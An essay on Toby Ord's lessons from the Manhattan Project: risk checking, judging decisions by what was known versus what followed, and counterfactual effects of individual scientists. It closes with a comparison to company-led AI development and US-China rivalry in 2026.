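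One danger might have stopped the Manhattan Project. In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that the heat of a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air or the oceans and destroy the world. Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, who later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk. Further calculations soon convinced the scientists that this could not happen. Ord praises them for checking, but objects that a few scientists who strongly wanted to continue did it in secret, with no outside review. He suggests that a separate team should have repeated the work, and another should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. That seems sensible, because the Los Alamos scientists later made a serious error. By Ord's account, a hydrogen bomb they tested in 1954 was three times as powerful as they had predicted.

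### Large effects and good effects

Someone can have a large effect on history and make it worse. Ord distinguishes between judging an act *ex ante*, by what the person knew at the time, and judging it *ex post*, by what followed. For example, buying fire insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down.

Urging the United States to start work on a bomb was reasonable given what was known in 1939. German scientists had discovered fission, and War on the Rocks quotes a description of American scientists whom the thought of German superiority "drove almost to panic". Germany turned out not to be racing to build a bomb, so Szilard had helped to start a race for which there was no German competitor. Einstein's regret at signing the letter reflected this outcome rather than what was known at the time, so it does not show that he was wrong to sign.

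In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Joshua Rovner, who studies intelligence, notes that Groves and other officials repeatedly played down signs that Germany had no significant programme. He finds this understandable because a false alarm would have done little harm, while missing a real German bomb could have been disastrous. His reasoning is convincing if we consider only the war with Germany, but the false alarm also helped produce a weapon that destroyed two Japanese cities, and Ord thinks the scientists' work did a good deal to speed up the Soviet bomb.

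A judgement based on the available evidence also has to change when the evidence does. Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and he left when that reason disappeared in late 1944. It was no longer a good reason for his colleagues to stay either, though they might have had others.

Better information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1943 some American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might already be able to contaminate Allied food. They stopped when further analysis made a German attack look unlikely. But Ord thinks German leaders would very probably have expanded their own programme if they had learned in 1942 how large the American one was.

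The table compares what several people hoped to achieve with what seems to have happened.

| Act | Intended effect | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard and Einstein's letter, 1939 | Keep the United States from falling behind Germany | A small committee, and little or no change in the bomb's date |
| Withholding American papers, 1940 | Keep new results, such as those on graphite and plutonium, from Germany | Little delay to Germany; Soviet physicists noticed the silence |
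| Sending British scientists to Los Alamos, from 1943 | An earlier Allied bomb | Help with the plutonium bomb, and access to its design for Klaus Fuchs |
| Rotblat's departure, 1944 | End his own part in the work | The same, with no known effect on the date |
| Advice against the hydrogen bomb, 1949 | Prevent a more dangerous arms race | At most a short delay, and evidence against Oppenheimer at his 1954 security hearing |

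Judging a decision by its results depends on a counterfactual, just as judging it by intentions does, even though it sounds more objective. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, twenty months after the United States tested one that an aircraft could carry. The weapons physicist Herbert York later argued that this lead was a sign of a missed opportunity to head off the race. Strauss had taken an earlier Soviet test, in August 1953, as proof that the United States had been right to hurry. The Soviet lag gives York's view some support, but nobody knows whether the Soviets would have stopped if the Americans had.

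### How far the comparison goes

Ord warns against expecting another technology to develop in the same way. He says chance could have produced a different outcome even in identical circumstances. He recommends treating the history of the bomb as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than a map, and using it to identify dangers and strategies.

He also lists differences: the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote, the new technologies he had in mind were not weapons, and companies or universities might develop them instead of national programmes. He is right about companies in the case of artificial intelligence in late 2026, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have built the strongest public models. The United States and China are rivals but not at war, and Axios reported that they had agreed to hold talks ("U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence'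 dialogue amid AI tensions", September 2026).

The claim that the technology is not a weapon has held up less well. "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a dispute that began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its models in autonomous weapons. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

If several companies, rather than governments, are working on the same problem, the wait for a substitute is likely to be short, so one person will have less effect on the date. A deliberate slowdown would also need more people to agree to it. Ord mentions the further worry that competing teams will neglect safety to finish first.

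He suggests studying other urgent projects with clearly defined teams: the space race, the codebreaking at Bletchley Park, radar and the sequencing of the human genome. He also recommends two less dramatic cases, the green revolution in agriculture and the development of semiconductors. Semiconductors would be an especially useful test because progress was gradual and spread among many groups. If the availability of substitutes matters as much as it seems to have for the atomic bomb, historians should find fewer people in the history of semiconductors who sped up or delayed a development by a year.
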